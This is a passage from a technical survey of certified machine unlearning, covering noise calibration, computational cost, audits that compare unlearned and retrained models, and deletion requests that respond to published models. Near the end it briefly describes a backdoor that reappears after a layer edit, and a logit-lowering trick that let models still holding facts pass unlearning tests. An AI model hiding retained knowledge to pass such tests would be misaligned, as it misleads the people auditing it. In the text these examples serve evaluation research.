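The second step fails for differential privacy, which compares datasets with no fixed retained part. Suppose a hospital publishes the median length of stay and sets the noise by how much adding or removing one record could change it. If the data contain two patients who both stayed 5 days, neither change moves the median, so the hospital adds no noise. If only one of them is in the data, adding a second patient could move the median a long way, so the hospital adds a lot of noise. Anyone who sees a published median of exactly 5 therefore knows that both patients are in the data.

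For unlearning, the noise level must not depend on the forget set either. Suppose the ten deleted values in the first example average 0.6, so they moved the mean by only 0.001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 would hide that shift. But if the noise is scaled to the shift, an observer who knows the retained data and learns the noise level can work out that the deleted values average either 0.4 or 0.6.

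Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, accept this so that they can add less noise. They certify one request at a time and use the same noise level on both sides of the comparison. In their experiments on image data, the noise needed for the same budget varied about tenfold between deleted records. The certificate does not cover what the noise level itself reveals, which they calculate separately.

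The benefit of retain sensitivity depends on the data. Heinzler and colleagues tested it on the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Global sensitivity has to allow for the heaviest possible link. In a network of migration within Austria, where one link weighs 28,010 but 95% weigh 40 or less, retain sensitivity reduced the noise by orders of magnitude. It made little difference in a Bitcoin trust network, where the weights are similar.

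For learners that minimise an average loss, less noise is needed when the loss curves steeply around its minimum, because a deletion then moves the minimum less. The worst-case analysis can rely only on λ, the curvature supplied by a regulariser, which is a penalty on large parameters. The retained data usually add curvature, bringing the total to λ_R, and the bound on the noise is then multiplied by λ/λ_R. In least squares on Californian census data, the data add curvature of 0.0048. With λ = 0.00001, the formula gives about 1/480 of the worst-case noise, but with λ = 0.1 it reduces the noise by only 5%. For the Newton-step unlearner of Sekhari and colleagues, the factor λ/λ_R is cubed.

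Less noise also made the models more accurate. Heinzler and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and unlearned with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. When regularisation was weak, worst-case noise left the classifiers close to random guessing, while noise based on retain sensitivity often brought them near the accuracy of retraining. The retain-sensitivity noise did not help enough in a least-squares version with 50 features, where the data added almost no curvature.

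A developer whose model is already differentially private may get a stronger deletion guarantee without adding more noise. Suppose Gaussian noise gives the model ε = 1 for one record, and the retain sensitivity for ten records is a tenth of the corresponding global sensitivity. Group privacy gives ε = 10 for deleting all ten, but the retain-sensitivity analysis gives ε = 1.

These results concern how much noise is necessary. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute retain sensitivity with less work than retraining.

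### Why accept noise at all

When an exact update is impractical, the alternative to noise is retraining, which is usually at least as accurate.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, proved this for the empty-request form. They considered estimating the mean of n vectors of length at most one, in d dimensions, when someone may choose up to m of them for deletion. Up to a constant factor, the lowest achievable squared error is

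1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

Retraining achieves 1/n + (m/n)². With 100 dimensions and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.98, so there is almost nothing to gain over retraining. Reducing the second term tenfold would require an ε of about 117, which provides no meaningful protection. Raising δ, even to 0.2, does not help either.

The algorithm for large ε exploits the definition. Given an empty request, it usually returns a model near the retained optimum, but occasionally returns a random model from a wider region that contains every possible full-data optimum. Given a real request, it usually returns a model near the optimum for the full data, including the deleted records. The occasional random choices keep the ratio of probabilities below e^ε.

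At budgets that protect anyone, then, the reason to accept noise is to save computation.

### The unlearning complexity ratio

Van Waerebeke and colleagues measure this saving by counting gradients, each computed from one randomly drawn retained record. The target is an excess risk of at most e, meaning that the expected loss on the retained data is within e of its minimum. The unlearning complexity ratio is the number of gradients the best certified unlearner needs to reach this target, divided by the number the best retraining algorithm needs. Both numbers are for the hardest loss in a given class. A ratio of 0.1 means that unlearning needs a tenth as many gradients as retraining, and a ratio of zero means that it needs none.

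They assume that:

- the loss on every record is strongly convex with curvature at least μ, and its slope is at most L;
- the unlearner starts from the exact minimum of the loss on all the data;
- it can draw retained records but not deleted ones;
- it satisfies the two-forget-set form.

The scale for e is e₀ = L²/(8μ), the largest excess risk that a model with all parameters at zero can have. Retraining takes on the order of e₀/e gradient evaluations.

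The mean example fits this framework if the loss is half the squared error. Then e₀ is 0.125, the excess risk of guessing 0.5 when the true mean is 0 or 1. Noise of 0.048 causes an excess risk of about 0.0012, or 1% of e₀, and noise of 0.024 causes a quarter of that. If half the retained values are 0 and half are 1, averaging 105 of them chosen at random is as accurate as the noisier answer, and matching the less noisy one takes about 410. The two-forget-set form therefore reduces the work that noise can replace from about 410 gradients to 105.

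### Three regimes

Let r be the deleted share of the data, d the number of parameters, and q = r/(1 − r).

| Regime | Target excess risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | e ≥ q(q + κ√d)e₀ | 0 |
| Efficient | e well above q²(1 + dκ²)e₀ | At most of order q²(1 + dκ²)e₀/e |
| Inefficient | e < c·q²(1 + κ²)e₀, for some constant c | At least some positive constant |

The first two results depend on how far a deletion can move the minimum. At the full-data minimum, the slopes from the retained and deleted records cancel, so the slope of the retained loss there is at most qL. With curvature μ, the retained minimum is therefore at most qL/μ away.

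In the trivial regime, the unlearner adds enough noise to hide this distance and stops. In the efficient regime, it adds all the noise first, unlike noisy fine-tuning, and then trains on the retained records. The computation this training needs scales with the square of the share of records deleted, so deleting a tenth as many records takes about a hundredth as much.

The inefficient result also requires that δ is between 10⁻⁸ and ε, and that the retained data can be split in any proportion. Strictly, the second condition excludes finite datasets. In the mean example, computing 990 gradients would use every retained value and give the exact answer, however small the target.

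### A case with 1% deleted

With r = 0.01, d = 100 and the same budget as before, q is 0.0101 and κ√d is 48.4. By the first row of the table, noise alone is then enough from about 0.49e₀ upward.

The published proof does not support this number because it replaces L²/μ, which is 8e₀, with e₀. The threshold should therefore be eight times as high, at 3.9e₀, which is useless because an all-zero model already achieves e₀. The loose bound is only part of the problem, since the noise the proof prescribes causes an excess risk of 0.96e₀ even for a simple quadratic loss.

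The proof also sets the noise to hide the distance from the trained model to the retained minimum, as if the comparison were with a noised reference. As in the mean example, the two-forget-set form may need twice as much noise. With both corrections, the threshold is 8q(q + 2κ√d)e₀. Noise alone has no proven use when 1% of the data is deleted, but when 0.1% is deleted it suffices from about 0.78e₀ upward.

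These slips do not affect the efficient regime, which is stated only up to a constant, but the constants matter to a developer. With 1% of the data deleted, q²(1 + dκ²) is 0.24. The proofs give upper bounds of about 15(e₀/e)² gradients for unlearning and 16e₀/e for retraining, so they guarantee almost no reduction in gradients for any target below e₀. With 0.1% deleted and the noise doubled, the unlearning bound falls to 0.6(e₀/e)². For a target of 0.1e₀, the bounds are then 60 gradients for unlearning and 160 for retraining.

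The inefficient regime begins below roughly a ten-thousandth of e₀. In the mean example, this is an error of 0.005, the most that the deletion could have moved the mean. Below that point, the old model is too inaccurate to help much. The theorems don't establish whether unlearning is efficient between this level and the efficient regime, because the lower bound lacks the factor d. "Inefficient" also refers to scaling, and the constants in the proofs are so loose that unlearning could still take thousands of times less computation than retraining.

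### How the lower bound swaps forget sets

The proof of the inefficient regime uses a voting problem. Each record carries a vote of +1 or −1, and the best model is proportional to the average of the retained votes. The unlearner must determine whether that average is slightly positive or slightly negative.

If the average is close enough to zero, the deleted votes can cancel it exactly. The trained model is then zero in both cases, so it provides no information to the unlearner, which has to sample about as many retained votes as retraining would.

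If the average is larger, the deleted votes cannot cancel it and the trained model gives the sign away. The proof removes this clue in stages. Suppose 1% of the votes are deleted:

1. The retained votes average 0.05 and the deleted votes are all −1, so the overall average is 0.0395.
2. Change the retained average to 0.0298 and make the deleted votes all +1. The overall average is still 0.0395, so the unlearner starts from the same model. It can notice the change only through the retained votes it samples.
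3. Keep the retained data and swap the deleted votes back to −1. The overall average falls to 0.0195 and the starting model changes. But the two-forget-set guarantee says that the probability of any outcome can change by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.
4. Repeat until the trained model is zero, then do the same from the negative side.

If the unlearner takes few samples and the chain has few swaps, the unlearner's output distribution is almost the same for both signs, so it must often get one of them wrong. With only a reference guarantee, each swap would have to go through the reference, which doubles the possible change in the output distribution.

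At ε = 0.1, one swap can change a probability by at most about 0.105. At ε = 1 the limit is about 1.72, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. The swaps therefore strengthen the bound only when ε is small.

### What the experiments measured

Van Waerebeke and colleagues compared the noise-first unlearner with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, deleting a random 1% of the data. They tested a synthetic loss adapted from the voting problem and a classifier for handwritten digits, averaging 50 runs for each. All three regimes appeared in both cases, and unlearning took much less computation than retraining over a large part of the range. The boundary of the trivial regime had roughly the predicted shape on the synthetic loss, but followed a square-root curve on the digits, which they attribute to the smoother loss.

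The digit experiment overstates the savings a developer could expect, for two reasons. It based the noise on the actual distance between the full-data and retained-data minima, which a developer can measure only by retraining. It also used values of κ from 0.01 to 100. At δ = 0.00001, a κ of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.8 under the standard formula, so the upper half of that range, on a logarithmic scale, offers little or no protection.

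The same choice affects their practical estimate. For a target of about e₀/n and κ near 1, which they call an average budget, they calculate that a developer can delete up to about √(n/d) of n records with little computation. With n = 1,000,000 records and d = 100 parameters, the limit is 100 deletions. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the same formula gives about 21.

In *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) found that standard methods can take longer than retraining to delete even a single record if it differs greatly from the rest of the data. They proposed a training method that is less sensitive to such records. Regehr and colleagues later found an error in the paper's accuracy analysis of a simpler method, which starts from the old model and adds noise at the end, and published a corrected bound.

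### Using the deleted records

The inefficient regime applies only to unlearners that cannot read the forget set. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, removed this restriction and also went back to a reference definition. At each step, their unlearner draws one retained and one deleted record and follows

(retained gradient at the current model) − (retained gradient at the old model) − q · (deleted gradient at the old model).

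The last two terms cancel on average because the gradients of the retained and deleted data offset each other at the old model. The unlearner therefore still moves toward the minimum of the retained data's loss. The first two terms are nearly equal while the model is close to its starting point, so their difference varies much less between records than a single gradient does.

For the mean, the formula does not contain the retained value. Averaging over the ten deleted values gives the retained mean directly, which is equivalent to subtracting those values from the total.

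If the loss is also smooth, the number of gradients grows in proportion to 1/e, up to logarithmic factors. The noise-first method's bound grows with 1/e², so it loses its advantage over retraining for small targets, while the new method keeps its advantage if the deleted share is small enough. In tests on handwritten digits with equal computation, the new method's excess risk was nearly a hundred times lower than the other methods' when 0.1% of the data were deleted. These tests again used κ = 1 and noise based on directly measured distances.

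## Testing a claimed guarantee

A proof can contain a mistake, and a correct proof may not apply to the software a developer runs. An outside examiner can look for either problem by running the learner and unlearner many times and searching for an outcome whose probability violates the promised bound. Suppose a property appears in 50% of unlearned models but in only 5% of reference models. The ratio is 10, so a claim with δ = 0 and ε below 2.3 is false. Finding one such outcome refutes a claim, but no number of tests can prove that none exists.

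### Comparing outputs with those of retrained models

A large network has too many parameters to compare distributions over them directly, so examiners usually compare outputs. Georgiev and colleagues proposed KLoM, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of margins, where the margin is how strongly a classifier prefers the correct class. They retrain 100 models without the forget set. They also train 100 models on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each. For every test image, they sort each group's margins into 20 bins and compute the KL divergence between the two histograms.

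A score of zero means the histograms match. Empty bins receive a probability of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. Georgiev and colleagues score images from the forget set, the retained data and a validation set. They report the 95th percentile as well as the average because a method can work for most images and fail badly for a few.

A large KLoM score can be evidence against a claimed guarantee, although KLoM does not estimate ε. At δ = 0, the log of the probability ratio never exceeds ε, so its average, the divergence, cannot exceed ε either. A true divergence of 4 would therefore refute any claim of ε below 4 with δ = 0 for the same reference. This reasoning fails when δ is positive, because rare outcomes can make the divergence arbitrarily large. A score from 100 models per group is also only an estimate of the divergence, with no stated error rate.

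The strongest earlier test was U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues introduced in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024). It is a membership inference attack with a separate decision rule for each example. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the outputs of models that learned and then unlearned the example, and another to the outputs of models that never saw it. The attacker then guesses which group a new model belongs to by checking which Gaussian fits its output better. U-LiRA beat a standard attack by a large margin on every unlearning method tested.

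A method passes if the attacker's accuracy is near 50%, and it can pass by ruining the model. Suppose unlearning always produces a classifier with a margin of 7 on every image. The attacker then concludes that every example was unlearned, which is right for the deleted examples and wrong for the unseen ones, so the accuracy is 50%. A random classifier can pass too. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent came close to a perfect U-LiRA score once it cut validation accuracy by 20%. KLoM detects such methods because retrained models do not behave this way.

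U-LiRA passes a constant classifier. Whether this is a mistake depends on which guarantee is claimed, because a constant classifier, like the all-zero model, fails only when the reference is retraining. KLoM tests against that reference when its reference distribution comes from retrained models. KLoM can also use other reference distributions, although the choice among them is somewhat arbitrary.

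Both tests date from 2024, and researchers have since extended them. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes RULI, an attack by Naderloui and colleagues that measures both unlearning and privacy risk for each example. Other researchers now examine the network's hidden layers, or estimate a lower bound on ε without retrained models.

### Swapping the deleted and unseen records

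*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) proposes a simple test that needs no retrained models. The examiner trains a model on data that includes Dev's record, deletes the record, and measures how much more often an attack labels Dev a former member than it does Eve, who was never in the data. The examiner then swaps the two patients, repeats the procedure and averages the results. If the attack labels Dev a member more often because his record looks typical, the averaging cancels that bias. Retraining therefore scores exactly zero against every attack, which an ordinary membership test cannot ensure.

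Tu and colleagues proved that a certificate relative to retraining limits the attacker's advantage, meaning this averaged difference, to

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, this limit is 0.92, and above ε = 1.1 it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage. First converting the certificate to a budget of 2ε for comparing two forget sets gives a tighter limit, (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1), which is 0.76 at ε = 1.

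Their experiments used differentially private models with ε of 50, 150 and 600. The results followed the expected trend, but they could not test the published limit, because it excludes nothing at these values. The attacks were also weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained without differential privacy scored 0.587 with no unlearning.

### Turning guesses into a lower bound on ε

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo convert an attack's success into a number that an examiner can compare with the claimed ε. The procedure has six steps:

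1. Fix the retained data and divide a separate pool of records into batches.
2. Draw half of the batches at random, train on them together with the retained data, and then unlearn all of them.
3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches the draw contained. The auditor compares the model's confidence on each record with its confidence in earlier calibration runs, where the draw was known, and may abstain on some batches.
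4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws and average the number of correct guesses.
5. Find the largest ε between pairs of forget sets that the score rules out with 95% confidence.
6. Halve it to obtain a lower bound on ε relative to a reference.

With six batches there are 20 possible draws, so a blind guess is completely right 5% of the time. If every pair of forget sets satisfies a budget of (ε′, 0), Bayes' rule limits the chance of a completely correct guess to

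e^(ε′)/(e^(ε′) + 19).

A reference claim of ε = 1 allows ε′ = 2 between forget sets, which limits an auditor's chance of identifying the exact draw to 28%. An auditor who identified it in 60 of 100 runs would have strong grounds to reject the claim. The published test also credits partly correct guesses by counting how many draws agree with a guess on a given number of batches.

The pairwise bound must be halved because two outputs can each be within ε of the reference and still be 2ε apart. At δ = 0, a pairwise lower bound of 6 therefore refutes any reference claim below ε = 3. It also refutes any two-forget-set claim below ε = 6, because that definition compares the forget sets directly.

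The auditor also knows the initial parameters and the order of the training batches. This is a fair test of methods whose proofs rely only on the noise added during unlearning. A method whose certificate depends on keeping the initialisation or batch order secret could fail this audit even if its guarantee holds.

### Results on images and Shakespeare

The CIFAR-100 experiments used a small image classifier with about 55% accuracy and a pool of 4,500 images. The Shakespeare experiments used a network that predicts the next character, with a pool of text from 33 of 300 speaking roles. For the heuristic methods, the auditor used 50 calibration runs and 10 test runs. The table gives the lower bounds on ε after halving.

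| Heuristic method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, split by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.4 |

The Newton-style update is certified for convex losses, but this image classifier's loss is not convex. The update's result shows how a valid proof can give developers false confidence when they ignore the proof's assumptions. Increasing the update's noise tenfold reduced the bound from 142.5 to 0.20, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

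These bounds apply to whole forget sets of about 2,250 images. By group privacy, a pairwise bound of 285 spread over 4,500 images implies only that adding or removing some image changes a probability by at least 6.5%. So the audit gives strong evidence against a small ε for the set, but it does not show that any particular image is badly exposed.

For certified methods, the auditor divided the same 4,500 images into six batches of 750. The published procedure uses 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible draws, followed by 100 test runs. This gave the bound of zero for Koloskova and colleagues' model-clipping method, even at a certified ε of 100,000, but it could not have refuted an ε that large. Even if the auditor had guessed correctly in all 100 test runs, the pairwise bound would have been about 6.4 and the final bound 3.2. The bound of zero does show that the auditor's guesses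 were close to chance.

The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retained data and adds noise. Its bounds were also very small. However, to meet the conditions of its proof, the experiment used a training procedure that reached only about 4% accuracy on the 100 classes, so the model had learned little that it could forget. The paper did not audit any certified method on Shakespeare.

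Simpler problems give a better idea of how much an audit can miss. Here the auditor compared a real deletion with an empty request, as in Sekhari and colleagues' definition, so no halving was necessary. For linear regression with noise added to the trained model, the audit's lower bound was 0.39 at a certified ε of 1 and 2.5 at a certified ε of 10. For Sekhari and colleagues' Newton-step method on a one-parameter loss, the lower bound was only 2.3 at a certified ε of 100. The audit used up to 200,000 test samples, far more than would be practical for a neural network.

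### Why the audit assumes δ = 0

Most certificates have a positive δ, and the main audit does not extend cleanly to them. Converting a reference claim into a pairwise one increases both ε and δ. The proof then multiplies the larger δ by the number of guesses the auditor could make, because it must allow for that δ on each one.

A design with 4,500 single-image batches has more than 10^1,900 possible guesses, so even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the bound useless. There are only 20 possible guesses with six batches and no abstentions, so a δ of 0.00001 would hardly matter at small ε. The problem therefore mainly affects the large designs that produced the highest bounds. Strictly, those bounds refute only claims with δ = 0. The empty-request audit needs no conversion, so it can use the certificate's own δ.

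### What language models reveal about the tests

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) checked whether common tests give sensible answers for models whose history is known. They used nine open language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, from five families, with five random seeds each, for 45 cases. In each case, they taught the model eight invented facts, four to be forgotten later and four to be kept. They trained a reference model the same way, but without the four facts to be forgotten. They then used several unlearning methods to produce 820 candidate models.

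One common test compares a candidate with the retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. Candidates that passed often still retained the facts, which showed when the questions were reworded. On new phrasings, their loss on the correct answer averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). Nats measure the natural log of a probability, so this difference makes the correct answer about 17 times as probable. KLoM can miss retained facts in the same way, because it also compares outputs only on inputs that the examiner selects.

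A single retrained model is also an imprecise target. Yang and Yeung retrained three times in one case from each family. The 90th percentile of the differences in loss on individual facts ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families. A candidate that differs from one reference by less than this may be as good as another retrained model.

The original test also used fixed pass marks, which even the retrained reference rarely met. The test required a loss of at most 0.5 on the kept facts and limited how much the model could change when someone taught it the deleted facts again. The retrained reference met both requirements in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the kept facts, met the loss requirement in only 4.

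Their best test that doesn't need a retrained model compares the deleted facts with invented facts that no model has seen. It rejects a candidate model if the deleted facts are consistently easier for that model, after allowing for how easy each fact was before the model learned anything. In a final check with new phrasings, the test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

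Whether the test could reject any candidate depended on the number of comparison facts. With four deleted facts and four comparison facts, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/70. Testing 20 candidates at once requires a p-value of 1/400 or lower for a rejection, so the test could not reject any of them, however much a model retained. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within the usual variation between retrained models.

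Yang and Yeung also tried to fool the tests by lowering the score of each correct answer by 10 before the model chose its output. This hides the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. The altered model passed the comparison with unseen facts in 28 of 45 cases. In 12 cases, it also came close enough to the retrained reference to pass every test based on outputs alone.

On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the test failed in the opposite direction. The retained data make many of the deleted facts easy to infer, so the retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on them, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions. The test rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds, because no realistic deletion could make the facts look unfamiliar. Yang and Yeung proved that, under their assumptions, an examiner without a retrained model can reliably choose a good candidate only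 if the available measurements determine how well a retrained model would know the deleted facts.

They then set new pass marks based on the reference's performance and the variation between retrained models. Under the revised test, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, where the test was most lenient because retraining varied most. When they applied the strictest family's tolerance to every model, only four candidates passed.

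### What a passed audit leaves open

Failing to refute a claimed guarantee in an audit does not prove it. The unlearner discussed earlier publishes a deleted record once in a thousand runs, so an audit of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing this failure. In the Shakespeare results, a less contrived example, the lower bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17, even though gradient ascent has no guarantee at all.

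Output tests also cannot show what remains inside a network. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any model there is another with identical outputs whose hidden layer still contains everything the original model computed. The extra features connect to the output with zero weight. An output test can therefore refute a certificate about parameters, because the certificate covers everything computed from them, but passing the test does not prove that the certificate holds.

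Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing every layer with the same layer in several retrained models. In one experiment, they edited a single layer of an image classifier to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misclassify images. The trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But earlier layers still stored the backdoor, and it returned after one to ten further training steps.

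An audit also covers only the access its attacker is given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran U-LiRA on models after exact deletion. The attack did no better than chance when it used only the model after deletion, but adding the model from before deletion let it separate deleted from unseen records with a score of 0.95 for batches of 250 deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Finally, an unlearner whose outputs agree across forget sets may still not be close to retraining. An auditor who compares forget sets will always find a lower bound of zero for the unlearner that adds a day to the correct average stay. To detect the extra day, the auditor has to retrain at least once and compare the results.

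## Deletion requests that depend on published models

People often decide whether to delete their data after seeing what a model reveals. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a user who sees no reason to remove her data from a language model's training set until an updated model starts repeating her personal information. Researchers call deletion requests adaptive when they respond to published models. With adaptive requests, the choice of which other records remain can depend on one person's record. An unlearner that perfectly imitates retraining on those remaining records will then reveal information about that person's record.

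### How a deleted record survives in the retained data

Chourasia and Shah illustrate this with a developer who publishes the sum of the records. An observer wants to know whether the dataset is {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The observer knows that if the published sum is negative, all users with negative values will ask for deletion, and otherwise all users with positive values will. The unlearner then publishes the exact sum of the remaining records.

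| Original records | First sum | Deleted | Left | Sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 | −2 |

The observer sees only the last column. If the sum is 2, the dataset contained −1, and if it is −2, the dataset contained 1. She has identified a deleted record without seeing the first sum or any of the requests.

The unlearner always returns the sum of the retained data, as exact retraining would. It therefore satisfies the retraining reference, the free reference and both self-referential forms with ε = δ = 0, so switching from a reference to a self-comparison makes no difference here. Chourasia and Shah check that the unlearner satisfies the definitions of Guo and colleagues and of Sekhari and colleagues. Both definitions hold the retained data fixed, so neither compares the two rows of the table, where the retained data are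 {2} in one and {−2} in the other.

A better unlearner would not help either. If the developer threw away every model and published only the remaining records, the observer would still learn the answer, because the developer had already published an exact sum and other people had reacted to it. Something similar could happen at a hospital. If a model exposes one patient of a small clinic, the clinic's other patients may ask for deletion too, and a later model that does badly on people like them suggests where the first patient was treated.

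### What the adaptive definition of 2021 covers

Gupta and colleagues were the first to define unlearning for adaptive requests, but they were addressing a different problem. Many unlearners rely on random choices made during training. If published models reveal those choices, people can base their deletion requests on them, and the unlearned model no longer resembles a retrained one.

Their example uses SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data:

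1. The dataset contains exactly two copies of every record, and the developer assigns the copies at random to three shards.
2. Each shard's model knows only the labels of its own records, and the three models vote. A record gets the right label only if its copies landed in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time.
3. Users delete every record that the vote labels correctly.
4. Both copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so the vote gets all of them wrong. Retraining would shuffle the records again and label about two-thirds correctly.

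SISA is exact when people choose their deletions in advance, but when deletions depend on the published models, its output is easy to distinguish from that of retraining. Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three image datasets. They used the models' confidence to guess which shard held each image, deleted the images from half of the shards, and checked whether those shards' models became less accurate than the rest. Adding modest noise during training stopped this attack.

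Their definition has three parameters, α, β and γ. In every round, with probability at least 1 − γ over the sequence of requests, the unlearner's output given that sequence must satisfy

P(output ∈ S) ≤ e^α · P(A(current data) ∈ S) + β

for every set S. The parameters α and β play the roles of ε and δ. Methods that are deterministic, or that draw their noise only after the request arrives, meet the definition without any change. Gupta and colleagues place the strongly convex methods of Guo, Neel, Sekhari and their colleagues in this group.

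For other methods, a guarantee for requests fixed in advance provably extends to adaptive ones if the published outputs are differentially private with respect to the training procedure's random choices. This form of privacy doesn't protect the people in the data. When the privacy budget runs out, the developer has to retrain.

The resulting guarantees are weak. For an ensemble of k shards whose published predictions have a privacy parameter ε, let s = ε²k. Ignoring constants and a further term, the theorem gives α = s and β = e^(−s/2). When α is 1, β is about 0.6, and reducing β to 0.01 requires an α above 9. Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants will not be useful in most realistic settings.

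The definition also does not rule out the sum example, which satisfies it with all three parameters at zero. It takes the sequence of requests as given and requires the model to resemble a retrained one, so it does not limit what the requests themselves reveal. Chourasia and Shah prove this with another example, in which the developer publishes a median and each request replaces one record. Users who have seen the first median copy it into nine randomly chosen records, and then the person whose value was the median replaces hers. With probability above 99%, the new median is still her old value, even though the unlearner recomputed it exactly.

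### Stored information that leaks over many releases

Chourasia and Shah describe another failure, which occurs even when all requests are fixed in advance. A certificate usually covers one published model at a time. If the developer keeps unpublished information about deleted records, each release can reveal a little of it without violating the certificate.

In their example, a hospital publishes the number of smokers in its data. It secretly counts the smokers among the deleted patients, and after the jth request it publishes

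current count + (deleted smokers)/j + Laplace noise with scale 1/ε.

The middle term is always between 0 and 1, so each release is (ε, 0)-indistinguishable from the current count plus the same noise. But a deleted smoker's record raises every later release by 1/j. Chourasia and Shah add up these shifts, obtain an infinite total, and conclude that an observer who waits long enough can identify the record.

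The infinite total means only that the probability ratio for the whole sequence has no upper limit. Very large ratios can be very rare, so that conclusion does not follow. The shifts shrink so quickly that, at ε = 1, an observer who sees every later release guesses correctly at most about 79% of the time, even for the first patient deleted.

The example works if the hospital instead adds one deleted patient's answer to each release, 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker, and keeps rotating through all the deleted patients. Each release still meets the same certificate. But at ε = 1, averaging 100 releases that include the same patient's answer reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.14, so an observer who knows the current counts can tell a 0 from a 1 almost every time.

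Both self-referential forms allow this too, because they compare only one output. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* uses a stricter "pathwise" certificate, which requires the whole sequence of published models to be indistinguishable from a sequence of retrained and noised models. In its analysis, the noise needed for T deletions grows with √T, so 100 deletions need ten times the noise required to certify each model separately at the same precision.

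The paper also counts the Newton steps needed for each deletion in high-dimensional regression models. If the developer may keep a secret, noiseless model between requests, one step is enough to certify each release separately and two are enough for the whole sequence. If the developer keeps only the published models, these numbers rise to two and three, because each update has to start from a noisy model. These results assume that the order of deletions is fixed in advance, so they do not cover the sum example.

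### The definition of Chourasia and Shah

Chourasia and Shah propose two changes to the definition. The unlearner must be stateless, which means it can use the current dataset, the request and the latest published model, but nothing else that depends on the data. Its output must also be indistinguishable from some random variable that does not depend on the deleted record.

To make this precise, they consider a requester, a strategy that may use up to p earlier models to choose each request. Requests replace records, so the dataset keeps its size. Let D₀ be the original dataset, and let D₀′ be the same dataset with the target record already replaced. For every requester and every step i, there must be a randomised procedure π such that, for every D₀,

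R_q(U(Dᵢ₋₁, uᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) ‖ π(D₀′)) ≤ ε.

Here uᵢ is the request that removes the target, θᵢ₋₁ is the previous model, and R_q is the Rényi divergence of order q. The bound applies in only one direction.

This definition still has a reference, π, which need not be retraining. It is nevertheless stricter than the free reference when requests are adaptive. A free reference receives the data that remain after everyone's requests, which may carry a trace of the target, but π receives D₀′, the original data without the target, and has to infer from it what the users would have done. In the sum example, D₀′ is the same whether the target was −1 or 1, so a single distribution would have to be close to both 2 and −2, and the unlearner fails. The difference disappears when requests are fixed in advance, because π can then apply them to D₀′.

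The formula does not mention differential privacy, but Chourasia and Shah show that it helps to meet the definition and that some privacy for the remaining records is unavoidable. If an unlearner meets the definition with budget ε_dd for requests fixed in advance, and every model is differentially private for the remaining records with budget ε_dp, then it meets the adaptive definition with

ε = ε_dd + p · ε_dp.

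If both budgets are 0.1 and the requester has seen ten earlier models, the total is 1.1.

The result in the other direction is weaker, since it proves that some privacy is necessary but doesn't require very much. Suppose an attacker has a test for whether a record is in the training data, and the probability of a positive result is 0.5 higher when the record is there, for both the learner and the unlearner. The theorem then rules out only values of ε below about 0.03, or 0.22 if q is unlimited.

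The definition has its own gap, because it bounds only what the first model after a deletion reveals. Chourasia and Shah argue that this bound also covers all later models, since the record is no longer in the data, but adaptive requests may have copied information about the record into the data that remain. Suppose the learner publishes an exact sum, and after each request the unlearner publishes only the sign of the current sum, +1 or −1, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 10. Each release is within ε = 0.1 of pure noise, so the definition holds however the users behave. But if later requests leave the sign unchanged, an observer can recover it by averaging 10,000 releases, and in the sum example the sign reveals the deleted record.

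Differential privacy for the first model limits this leak by limiting what users can learn from the model and pass on. A developer who follows this approach therefore needs a stateless unlearner, a reference independent of the deleted record, and differential privacy for everyone else from the first release.

### People who did not ask for deletion

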